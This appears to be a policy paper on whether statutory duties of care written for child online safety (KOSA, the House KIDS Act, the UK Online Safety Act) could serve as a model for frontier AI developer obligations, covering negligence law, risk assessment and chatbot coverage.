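# Child-safety duties of care as a model for frontier AI developer obligations

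## What a duty of care is, and the argument for borrowing one

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take precautions against harming other people. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, doctors to patients and employers to staff. In recent years lawmakers in Britain, the United States and Australia have tried to place a similar duty on firms that run online services, often to protect children from how those firms design their products. Other lawmakers have used some of the same wording when drafting rules for the most capable AI models. The question is whether a duty written to protect children from product design can also address the risk that an AI model helps cause a catastrophe.

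### Negligence and reasonable care

The idea of a duty of care comes from negligence, a branch of tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful injuries. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates negligence with a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road. If such a driver hits someone on a crossing and breaks her leg, the pedestrian must prove four things to win compensation: duty, breach, causation and damage.

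The driver owed the pedestrian a duty because every motorist owes reasonable care to pedestrians and other drivers. Looking at a phone breached that duty, since a careful driver watches the road. Causation has two parts. First, the pedestrian must show that she would have escaped injury if the driver had been careful. If she ran out from behind a van so late that an attentive driver would also have hit her, her claim fails. Second, she must show that the link between the carelessness and the injury is direct enough. Courts usually look to foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the driver's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. A broken leg meets this test, but a stranger's death across town because the nearest ambulance was busy with the pedestrian probably does not.

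Damage means an injury that the law recognises. Courts readily accept broken bones and dented cars, but are much less willing to accept lost revenue on its own. Woods and Perrin (2019) point out in *Online harm reduction* that English courts have also been reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, which matters a good deal for claims about social media. If the driver reads the same message and hits nobody, he is just as careless, but nobody can sue him for negligence.

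Reasonable care is the amount of precaution that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same situation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, covers both doing something a reasonably careful person would not do and failing to do something such a person would do. Its notes quote the state's supreme court as saying that the standard stays constant but the care it demands rises with the risk, which matters for dangerous technologies. For example, the driver of a petrol tanker has to take more care than a cyclist.

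Fathom, an AI policy organisation, lists the factors that courts weigh: how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, and how heavy a burden further precautions would impose. The American judge Learned Hand turned them into an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so a reasonable firm pays for the precaution. If the possible loss were $500 million, the expected loss would be $500,000 and the firm could decline. Juries rarely do this sum, and often nobody knows P. They also hear about industry customs and safety standards, which courts treat as strong evidence of what care required.

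Reasonable care does not require eliminating all risk. Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not negligent, while speeding at night on a winding residential road may well be negligent.

Under strict liability, people can be liable for harm however careful they were. Weil, a law professor, gives two examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*: a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and someone who blasts dynamite nearby. Both must pay for the injuries they cause because the law classes their activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants similar treatment for frontier AI. In the related field of product liability, a person hurt by a defective product can often recover from the seller without proving carelessness. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that product liability is only partly strict, since some of its rules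 work much like negligence and the mix varies by state. They also doubt that courts will quickly add AI development to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities. In a separate article, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main tort basis for governing the development and release of general-purpose models.

The choice matters when borrowing a model for AI developers because a duty to take reasonable care holds a firm responsible for inadequate precautions, whereas strict liability holds it responsible for bad outcomes, including those that no sensible precaution would have prevented.

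### Duties from courts and duties from legislatures

The driver's duty is a common-law duty, meaning that judges developed it case by case, and people usually enforce it by suing after an injury. Legislatures can also ban careless conduct itself, such as using a phone at the wheel, so that police can stop and fine a driver who has hit nobody.

A statutory duty of care applies that approach to a broad standard instead of a single banned act. Woods and Perrin based their 2019 proposal, made four years before the UK's Online Safety Act, on workplace safety law. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a regulator enforces it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk, which is a stricter test than Hand's even balance. Woods and Perrin wanted the same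 structure for social media, with Parliament naming the harms, companies choosing the precautions, and a regulator judging whether they were good enough.

Under Woods and Perrin's proposal, the regulator would therefore not need to trace any particular person's injury to the company's conduct. It would examine the system, have companies test for harm, and fine those that failed to cooperate or to reduce the harm. Individuals could not sue for breach of the duty.

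A statutory duty of care doesn't need a regulator. Britain's Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 puts a duty of care on occupiers of land and has no regulator behind it. Australia has chosen both regulatory and private enforcement. Its parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care in November 2026 that requires online services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harms, including harms from platform features. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* gives the maximum penalty as 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, and also reports a private right of action. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* describes the right to claim damages as extending to harm from AI services. Who wrote a duty therefore doesn't determine who may enforce it, although court-made duties usually go with private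 suits and statutory ones often go with regulators.

The two systems also interact. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a firm breaks a statute meant to prevent a certain harm, and that harm follows, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If the firm obeys the statute, a court can still find that reasonable care required more, unless the legislature has created a safe harbour, a rule that treats a firm as compliant if it follows specified measures.

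### The firms and the laws

A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define these firms by computing power, cost or revenue. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps in training) and applied its heaviest duties only to those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A deployer is a firm that offers a product or service running on an AI model, whether or not it trained the model. A homework-help company that licenses a model is a deployer, and a developer that runs its own chatbot is both.

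Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI model causes mass casualties or very large damage. The thresholds differ between laws. Weil gives the example of an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon.

The US Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to design features with reasonable care to avoid harming minors. It stalled in the Senate on September 30, 2026, when Senator Rand Paul objected to passing it by unanimous consent. The House has already passed an alternative, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

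The UK Online Safety Act, which became law in 2023, requires search engines and services that carry users' posts to assess the risks they create and protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees the Act and can fine firms that don't comply (Hatheway, *Online Safety Regulation*).

Companion-chatbot bills cover AI systems that simulate a personal relationship with the user. California's governor vetoed one such bill, AB 1064, which according to CHILD USA's summary would have kept minors from using companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of sexual roleplay or encouraging self-harm.

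The frontier AI bills begin with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Its final version would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of "critical harm", according to an article in Lawfare.

New York has enacted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Before its enactment, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* described a version that required developers to implement written safety and security protocols before deploying a frontier model.

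The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Utah's HB 286 covered both child safety and frontier AI. It would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, a child protection plan. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Requiring developers to publish plans, however, is different from imposing a duty of care on them.

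### Six conditions for borrowing

The argument for borrowing a duty of care is that general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to write a rule for each. Woods and Perrin favour such duties for places like parks, pubs and offices for the same reason. They saw social media as similarly varied, and general-purpose AI is even more so. A duty framed around an outcome lets the firm, which knows its product best, choose the precautions, and it need not go out of date with every new release. The online duty already adapts a workplace law, so a duty for frontier developers would extend the same idea. It could also draw on the political support for child-safety duties: 45 state and territorial attorneys general, from both parties, endorsed the Senate version of KOSA in November 2026.

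Whether a duty of care can be transferred from child safety to frontier AI depends on six conditions. Advocates seldom set them out together, so the list is a reconstruction of what their argument requires. If one condition fails, a duty of care would still have some value, but another instrument, such as licensing, mandatory disclosure or strict liability, would have to fill the gap.

1. The duty attaches to something definable. A driver knows that care concerns lookout, speed and control. In child-safety law the object is often a design feature, a part of the product that its maker chose, such as infinite scroll. For a frontier developer it might have to be a model capability: what the model can do when someone prompts it or gives it tools, whether or not the developer intended it. If nobody can define the object, the firm does not know what to change, and a court has nothing to measure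 against a reasonable firm's conduct.

2. The firm owes the duty to the people at risk. Common-law negligence is generous here, since van der Merwe and colleagues describe a general duty to everyone whom an activity foreseeably endangers. Child-safety statutes tend to name a narrower group, typically minors who use the service. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have touched the model, and a duty that stopped at its users would leave them out.

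3. The harm is foreseeable. British case law does not blame an employer for failing to guard against an unknown danger, and American courts usually refuse damages for unforeseeable injuries. The test is elastic. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. If a catastrophe falls outside the test, a developer that ignored the possibility has breached nothing.

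4. Somebody can enforce the duty before harm occurs. Lawsuits after the event work tolerably for broken legs, because a driver or an insurer can usually pay for one. They work badly for harms larger than the firm. A company worth $100 billion stands to lose at most $100 billion, whether the damage comes to that sum or to ten times as much, so the threat of damages stops adding any incentive at the point where the stakes are highest. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law needs safety rules alongside it, with penalties for breaking them. Without early enforcement, the borrowed duty would add little to the negligence law that already applies to AI developers.

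5. The standard is clear enough to follow. Fathom's complaint about negligence is that judges and juries without technical expertise settle what care required, and do so only after the injury, perhaps ten years after the developer chose its tests and safeguards. A regulator can publish guidance sooner, but vagueness has costs there too. Hatheway warns that platforms facing unclear duties may restrict whole categories of material, including material that helps people recover from self-harm. Lawyers call this over-compliance: a firm gives up lawful or useful activity, beyond anything the law requires, to stay clear of liability. An unclear duty on AI developers could produce the same caution, or a pile of paperwork, with no gain in safety.

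6. The law can assign the duty to the right firm. On the road one person holds both the phone and the steering wheel. An AI product may involve a developer that trained the model, a second company that altered it, a deployer that sells it and a customer who misuses it. The homework-help company can decide who gets an account and what its chatbot may discuss, but it probably cannot test the underlying model for help with weapons. The developer can run that test and may know nothing about the company's pupils. If the law puts a precaution on the firm that cannot take it, that firm bears the cost and the danger stays where it was.

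## The Kids Online Safety Act's duty over design features

KOSA's duty of care is in section 102, which consists of a long sentence, a list of seven harms and two rules on how to read them. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the current bill, S. 1748. The wording below comes from the version they introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee amended it on August 5, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a comparison from later that month, shows that the amended bill keeps the central phrase, the seven harms, the types of service covered and the knowledge standard. It doesn't quote the tests for foreseeability and contribution, so the committee may have altered those.

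### Section 102, phrase by phrase

A covered platform must "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to avoid or reduce the listed harms to minors (people under 17). The bill's definitions do not cover "reasonable care", so a court would presumably take its meaning from negligence law. A platform would not breach the duty merely because a minor was harmed.

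Creation and implementation are different decisions. A firm creates autoplay when it builds a player that starts the next video without a tap, and implements it when it chooses who gets it, at what hours and with what default setting. Evidence about a feature's effects often arrives only after launch, but on the natural reading, a firm that keeps running the feature is still implementing it. The attorneys general who back the bill also see the duty as an ongoing standard, according to Biometric Update.

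A design feature is any component of the platform that "will encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors" there. The bill gives examples:

- infinite scrolling and autoplay
- rewards for frequent or lengthy use
- notifications and push alerts
- badges
- personalised features, including recommendation systems that run on users' data
- in-game purchases
- filters that alter a person's appearance

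The list is open, so a firm can't escape by inventing something new. What counts is the feature's effect on minors' use, whatever the firm intended, and a platform can measure that effect by giving the feature to some users and withholding it from others. The definition also has an outer edge. An understaffed complaints desk may do children a lot of harm, but it doesn't draw them in, so it probably isn't a design feature. (Section 103 deals with complaints separately.)

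The list of harms, by contrast, is closed:

1. eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviours
2. depressive and anxiety disorders, if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive usage
3. patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage
4. physical violence, or harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity
5. sexual exploitation and abuse
6. the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
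7. financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Compulsive usage means persistent, repetitive use that "significantly impacts" a major life activity such as sleeping, learning or socialising. If an appearance filter leaves a teenager unhappy with her face but causes none of the listed harms, section 102 does not require the platform to act.

Even for listed harms, the duty applies only where "a reasonable and prudent person" would agree on two points. One is that the platform could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This hypothetical outsider judges foreseeability by what the platform was in a position to see, so its internal research and usage data count. A firm's sincere belief that a feature is harmless would not help it if its own studies contained evidence that it was harmful.

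The design feature must also be "a contributing factor" to the harm, which is a weaker requirement than the ordinary causation test in negligence. Eating disorders usually have several causes, and hardly anyone could prove that a particular child would have stayed well without a particular app. The bill sets no minimum size for the contribution. It refers to harms to minors in the plural, so evidence from many users would plausibly be enough.

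Section 103 requires platforms to provide safeguards for users they know are minors. The bill defines knowledge as "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Section 102 as introduced has no knowledge requirement. It applies to any covered service that minors use or are reasonably likely to use, so a platform could not avoid the duty by declining to ask users' ages.

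Two rules of construction limit the duty. It does not require a platform to stop minors from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content", or from finding information about how to prevent or reduce the listed harms. No government body may enforce the duty based on the viewpoint users express in protected speech.

### Autoplay at one in the morning

Suppose a video app plays one clip after another to a 14-year-old on school nights. Its records show that she watched past midnight on 20 of the last 30 nights, and that she twice set a time limit and then switched it off.

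The app is a covered platform because it is a video streaming service that minors use. She is under 17, and autoplay is a listed design feature. The harm is the third one listed, patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage. It doesn't require a doctor's diagnosis, and the definition of compulsive usage includes lost sleep as an effect. If the complaint were that she had become depressed, a diagnosis would matter, and so would the depression's link to compulsive use.

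Foreseeability looks straightforward to show, since the platform holds the records. Contribution is harder because the teenager might have stayed up anyway. If the platform switched autoplay off after 11 p.m. for a random half of its teenage accounts and late-night viewing on those accounts fell by a fifth, a prudent person would probably agree that autoplay contributes. If viewing did not change, the case would fail on contribution.

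The remaining question is whether the firm took reasonable care. If the night-time switch costs the firm 0.3 per cent of its revenue, a court weighing burden against risk would probably expect the firm to use it, or something that works as well. But if the firm had tried the switch, found that teenagers moved to a rival app, and replaced the switch with a prompt that worked better, it would have a good defence even though this girl was still awake at 1 a.m.

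The Act's rules of construction would not change the outcome on these facts. If she had searched for each video by name, the platform would have no duty to stop her. A regulator could object to autoplay at that hour but not to the opinions in the clips.

Section 103 would require platforms to limit autoplay by default for users they know are minors, which would settle much of this case without any argument about reasonable care. The duty of care would matter if the girl had registered as a 19-year-old and the platform had no good reason to doubt it, if the default proved useless, or if a platform introduced a feature that Congress had not anticipated.

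### How the duty narrowed

Congress has considered versions of KOSA since 2022. The Senate passed one in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

Five days before the vote, Senator Rand Paul called the bill's duty of care "unprecedented" and objected to its covering harms associated with mental health, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). The 2025 text requires clinically diagnosable symptoms for anxiety and depression, and a link to compulsive usage. It also has the prudent-person tests and the bar on viewpoint-based enforcement. Each of these limits makes it harder to base a case on what users post, so the sponsors were probably trying to answer critics who feared that the duty would reach lawful speech. Paul still argues that platforms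 would remove protected material to avoid liability.

House versions of the bill first narrowed the duty and then dropped it. A House committee approved its own amended version, H.R. 7891, in September 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024). Substitute text published for that meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) borrowed from disability law and counted use as compulsive only if it "substantially limits" a major life activity, which is a harder test to meet than the Senate's "significantly impacts". The December 2025 *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6484* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) has a section on preventing harm to minors but none headed duty of care.

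The Senate committee, by contrast, kept the duty in August 2026. Judging by the Congressional Research Service's comparison, it removed none of the seven harms.

### The House's alternative

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), on June 29, 2026, with 162 Republicans and 104 Democrats in favour and 32 Republicans and 85 Democrats against (Biometric Update, *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*). One part of the package has the same name as the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, but the text in the Congressional Record (2026) differs from the Senate bill on most of the points that matter.

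| | S. 1748 (Senate) | H.R. 7757 (House) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in creating and implementing design features | "Reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" |
| Harms | Seven, including compulsive usage, eating disorders and suicidal behaviours | Four: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol; financial harm from deception |
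| Qualifications | The harm is foreseeable and the feature contributes to it | The policies suit the platform's size and complexity |
| Knowing that a user is a minor | Actual knowledge, or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances | Knew or should have known |
| Services | Online platforms, video games, messaging apps and video streaming | Services mainly for sharing users' content, with accounts that others can search for and follow |

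Drug dealing, a harm on both lists, shows the legal difference. Suppose dealers sell pills to teenagers through an app's disappearing messages, and that the feature makes teenagers use the app more. Under the Senate bill, the regulator could argue that the firm breached its duty by offering the feature, because a reasonable firm would never have let strangers send such messages to 15-year-olds. Under the House bill, the firm could point to its ban on drug dealing, its detection software, its moderators and its record of closing dealers' accounts. If those measures are reasonable and the firm enforces them, it has complied with this provision and can keep the feature. A separate provision would still require it to let teenagers turn disappearing messages off.

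The gap is slightly smaller than it looks, because "practices" is a broad word and a court could conceivably find that offering the feature to 15-year-olds is itself an unreasonable practice. The drafters seem to have anticipated that reading, since the House text provides that nothing in the provision may be construed to "impose a duty of care on a provider of a covered platform".

The House bill would be easier to enforce in one respect. A regulator who found that a firm had no policy on sexual exploitation would not have to show that the harm was foreseeable or that any feature contributed to it. The two bills' knowledge standards may also be similar in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts will likely read "should have known" to cover what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. An account that lists the user's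 school year would probably satisfy either test.

The House text also preserves state tort and product liability law, so a firm could still owe its users a common-law duty of care. But an injured family would find it harder to base that duty on the federal Act.

Autoplay at one in the morning falls outside the four harms in the House bill. Another provision of that bill would still make the platform limit features that encourage compulsive usage, with the most protective setting on by default, for anyone it knows or should know is a minor. The platform would comply by supplying that setting, whereas under the Senate bill the setting would also have to be adequate. Specific rules like this are easier to follow than a duty of care, but Congress has to think of each one in advance.

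### Would a general-purpose chatbot be a covered platform?

The Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748) probably doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot. The bill covers four kinds of service. One is an "online platform", which "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", and a person who asks a chatbot for help with an essay is not in a community forum. Two others are video streaming services and video games, and a chatbot isn't a video streaming service or, ordinarily, a video game.

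The best argument that the bill covers chatbots is that they are "messaging applications", since the bill doesn't define the term and people do exchange messages with chatbots. But the term ordinarily means an app for messaging other people. The bill's exception for certain text-message services supports that reading, because it describes messages passing from a sender to a recipient. A court might read the term more broadly, though it would be odd for Congress to cover the whole chatbot industry through an undefined term.

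Whether the duty covers a chatbot depends a good deal on where it is offered. If a social network builds one into its app, the chatbot is a component of a covered platform. If it also increases the time teenagers spend there, it fits the definition of a design feature, and the network owes reasonable care in building and running it. The same model on its own website would probably not be covered. For a service where users publish chatbot characters for each other to find and discuss, coverage would depend on whether that forum was its predominant function.

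The bill also exempts products that work primarily as business-to-business software. A developer that only sells other companies access to its model would fall outside the duty, even if one of those companies put the model into an app for teenagers.

A stand-alone chatbot fits the House's definition even less well, because it has no searchable accounts to follow and sharing users' content is not its primary purpose. The KIDS Act regulates chatbots in a separate title. The Senate committee similarly approved two separate chatbot bills, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, on the same day as KOSA. Both chambers appear to think chatbots need their own rules. The attorneys general nonetheless cited the spread of AI products among children as a reason to pass KOSA, which in its current form would not apply to many of those products.

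### Where the bills stand

Neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act is law. By early December 2026, news coverage showed no vote on them in either chamber since Paul blocked KOSA on September 30. His objection prevented only passage by unanimous consent, so the Senate can still hold an ordinary vote on the bill. Blumenthal urged colleagues to pass it as soon as they returned from the midterm elections, according to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026). The Senate was due back on November 9.

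Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to start again with a new bill. To pass a law before then, the chambers would have to agree on a single text, and Blackburn and Blumenthal have said they will not support one without the duty of care that the House version expressly disclaims. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It isn't obvious which version that favours, given that House Democrats split 104 to 85 on the KIDS Act.

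## The UK Online Safety Act's risk assessments and proportionate measures

KOSA would set a standard of care and leave others to work out what it requires in a particular case. The UK Online Safety Act requires firms to assess the risks to children, act on what they find and keep records. A regulator publishes measures that will satisfy those duties. The Act is about 300 pages long and looks quite unlike the short duty of care that inspired it.

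### The workplace model

Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former Cabinet Office official who helped set up Ofcom, began publishing their proposal in early 2018 through Carnegie UK Trust, a charity. They compared a social network to a public space built by a company. What happens there depends on the company's decisions about terms of service, software and staffing. British law had long held the owners of physical spaces responsible for similar decisions.

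The early version of Woods and Perrin's duty of care, restated in *Internet Harm Reduction* (2019), would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. By April 2019 they had moved closer to the language of workplace safety, proposing that operators be required to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their services did not harm users. A second part of the duty would protect people who had never signed up, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate images of her on a site she doesn't use.

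Woods and Perrin also wanted companies to act before the science was settled. Platforms update their software almost continuously, so a product may be gone before a long randomised trial of it ends. They therefore relied on the precautionary principle, under which good but inconclusive evidence of harm can justify precautions.

### Breach without injury

The workplace law behind the proposal is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects everyone else whom the business may affect. Section 3 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that those people "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". An employer can breach this duty by exposing people to a risk, even if nobody is hurt.

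The courts confirmed this in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at a museum building. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because "risk" in section 3 means a possibility of danger. The court thought that requiring more would have made a central part of the Act largely ineffective.

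The rule also matters when somebody gets hurt. The Court of Appeal's *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015) concerned a small engineering firm that had designed a pedestrian crossing at Luton Airport. A lorry killed a passenger there in 2009. A jury acquitted the driver of causing death by careless driving, but another jury convicted the design firm under section 3, and the judge fined it £70,000. Prosecutors criticised the crossing's narrow width, its missing give-way lines and a gap in its guard rails, but they did not have to prove that any of these caused the death.

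Prosecutors had to prove that the way the firm ran its business created a material risk to people it did not employ. The firm then had to show that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. In an ordinary negligence claim, by contrast, the injured person has to prove carelessness.

A prosecutor may not need to explain what caused a fault. In *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), a fire door swung shut as a buggy carried a passenger through it, and a protruding screw tore the skin from her finger. Nobody knew why the door had closed, but the High Court held that the protruding screw and the door's closing when it should have stayed open were enough evidence of exposure to risk for the case to continue. A similar rule would help a regulator of AI models, since developers often cannot say why a model behaved as it did.

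Courts exclude trivial and fanciful risks, so the Act doesn't require firms to guard against everything. In the Luton case, the Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hope's description of a material risk as one that "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". A developer accused of exposing the public to catastrophic risk would presumably argue that the danger was hypothetical.

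Two other parts of British workplace law are relevant to frontier AI, although neither features much in the debate about children. Section 6 of the 1974 Act requires anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work to carry out any necessary research to discover its risks, and to eliminate or minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable. A designer therefore cannot use ignorance of a risk as an excuse if it never looked for that risk. Woods and Perrin also note that more specific rules supplement the general duties where the hazard is very large. Regulations govern major accident hazards, such as explosions at chemical plants, and some activities, such as storing explosives, need a licence.

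### One duty becomes several

The idea gained support quickly. The Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* lists two parliamentary committees, the UK's Chief Medical Officers, the Children's Commissioner and the Labour Party among those that recommended slightly different forms of a duty of care. In April 2019 the government's Online Harms White Paper proposed its own version, a single statutory duty on companies to take responsibility for their users' safety, with a regulator to enforce it.

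Two years later, the UK government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) kept "duties of care" as a heading but split that duty into separate duties on risk assessment, illegal content, children's safety and, for some services, adults' safety. Carnegie UK tried to restore the original idea in its *Revised Online Safety Bill* (2021), which began with an overarching duty to take "appropriate and reasonable steps" to make services safe by design. Parliament kept the separate duties, except the one to protect adults.

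That duty covered lawful material that could harm adults, such as some kinds of abuse and content about self-harm. It would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks and say in their terms of service how they would treat such material, but not to delete it. Critics, including many Conservative MPs, argued that platforms would delete lawful speech anyway to be safe, and that ministers should not draw up lists of undesirable legal opinions. The government dropped the duty in November 2022. The Act instead makes the largest platforms enforce their own terms consistently and give adults tools to filter what they see.

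The duties to protect children from lawful but harmful material remained, probably because limiting what children see raises a weaker free-speech objection than limiting what adults see. That objection would also be weaker against a duty on AI developers to stop their models from helping someone make a nerve agent.

### The children's duties in order

Suppose the video app that kept a 14-year-old awake after midnight also operates in Britain. It has to take four steps.

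The firm begins with an access assessment to determine whether children can use the service and, if so, whether a significant number do or are likely to. Only a firm whose age checks normally keep children out may conclude that they cannot use the service. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant", but an app popular with teenagers clearly qualifies. Ofcom doesn't have to show that the firm knew any particular user's age.

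The firm must next carry out a "suitable and sufficient" children's risk assessment. It has to consider how likely children of different ages are to meet several kinds of harmful content, and how badly each could harm them. The most serious are pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The list also includes bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts and any other content that could significantly harm an appreciable number of children. The firm must consider its algorithms and any features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay, which the Act gives as an example. Suppose the app's engineers open test accounts as 14-year-olds, watch a few clips about dieting, and find that within an hour half of the app's recommendations promote extreme weight loss. That finding belongs in the assessment. The firm must also carry out a further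 assessment before it makes any significant change to the service's design.

Section 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) then requires the provider to take "proportionate measures relating to the design or operation of the service" that effectively reduce and control the risks to children identified in its assessment. What is proportionate depends on those findings and on the provider's size and capacity. A global platform might have to rebuild its recommendation system, while a hobbyists' forum run by two volunteers might only need clear rules and a moderator. A stricter duty applies to the most serious content. The provider must use systems designed to prevent children from encountering it, and these must include highly effective age checks unless the provider bans that content for everyone.

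The Act's allowance for a provider's size makes sense for forums but would fit frontier AI less well, because a developer with 50 staff could release a model as dangerous as one from a company with 5,000. A duty for frontier AI developers would need to give more weight to the severity of the risk than to the developer's size.

The Act requires the risk assessment to cover autoplay itself, and the safety duty refers back to the risks in that assessment. But the Act mostly defines harm to children by the content they encounter, so if the 14-year-old lost sleep watching harmless cookery videos, it isn't clear that the app would have to do anything. The Senate's version of KOSA deals with her case more directly because it lists compulsive usage as a harm.

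Finally, the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the firm to keep a written record of each risk assessment and of the measures it has taken under Ofcom's codes. If it has chosen a different measure, it must record that measure and how it meets the duty. It must also review its compliance regularly. The engineers' finding about weight-loss clips is then on file, and the regulator can ask what the firm did about it even if no child has fallen ill.

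### Codes of practice as a safe harbour

"Proportionate" would be hard to apply without further guidance, so the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for codes of practice, which Ofcom drafts and Parliament can reject. The codes offer a safe harbour: the law treats a provider as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty. A provider may use other measures, but then it has to persuade Ofcom that they work.

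Ofcom's children's code for services that carry users' posts took effect in July 2025. For example, if a service has a recommendation system and its risk assessment finds a medium or high risk of the most serious content, it should set the system to keep material likely to be of that kind out of children's feeds. A service that offers group chats and has found a medium or high risk of harms such as bullying should also let children accept or decline invitations, so that nobody can add them to a group without their agreement.

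The firm that runs the video app would have to adopt the first measure or something equally good. It might, for example, stop recommending videos to under-16s and show them only channels they had chosen to follow. The code does not mention that option, but the firm could record its reasons and defend the choice.

Codes are easier to revise than statutes. On November 16, 2026, Murray, the minister for online safety, laid amendments to four codes and a new code before Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). These changes did not require Parliament to amend the Act. The drafts recommend that services remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds, use hash matching (which compares uploads with a database of known illegal material), and use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images.

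Under the 1974 Act, if an employer ignores an approved safety code, a court will find against it on that point unless it proves that it complied in some other way. But following the code does not guarantee that the employer is safe from prosecution. The Online Safety Act does protect platforms that follow its codes, which gives firms more certainty and makes Ofcom's drafting of the codes much more important.

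### Which chatbots the Act covers

Eight in ten children in the UK now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The Online Safety Act covers chatbots only when they resemble a social network or a search engine, or can produce pornography.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) states that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

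The *Online Safety Act 2023* would treat three products built on the same language model differently. The Act does not apply to the first, a plain chat window with no web search, no sharing between users and no pornography. The second has live web search, which makes it a search service. The third lets users create characters and publish them for other people to talk to, which makes it a user-to-user service, defined in the Act as one where users may encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. Even if all three gave a 14-year-old the same tips for hiding weight loss from her parents, their legal treatment would differ because of features that have little to do with the advice.

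This gap became a political problem in early 2026, when the Grok chatbot generated sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom could open an investigation because the social network X had built Grok into its platform. A stand-alone chatbot that did the same might have been beyond Ofcom's powers, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026).

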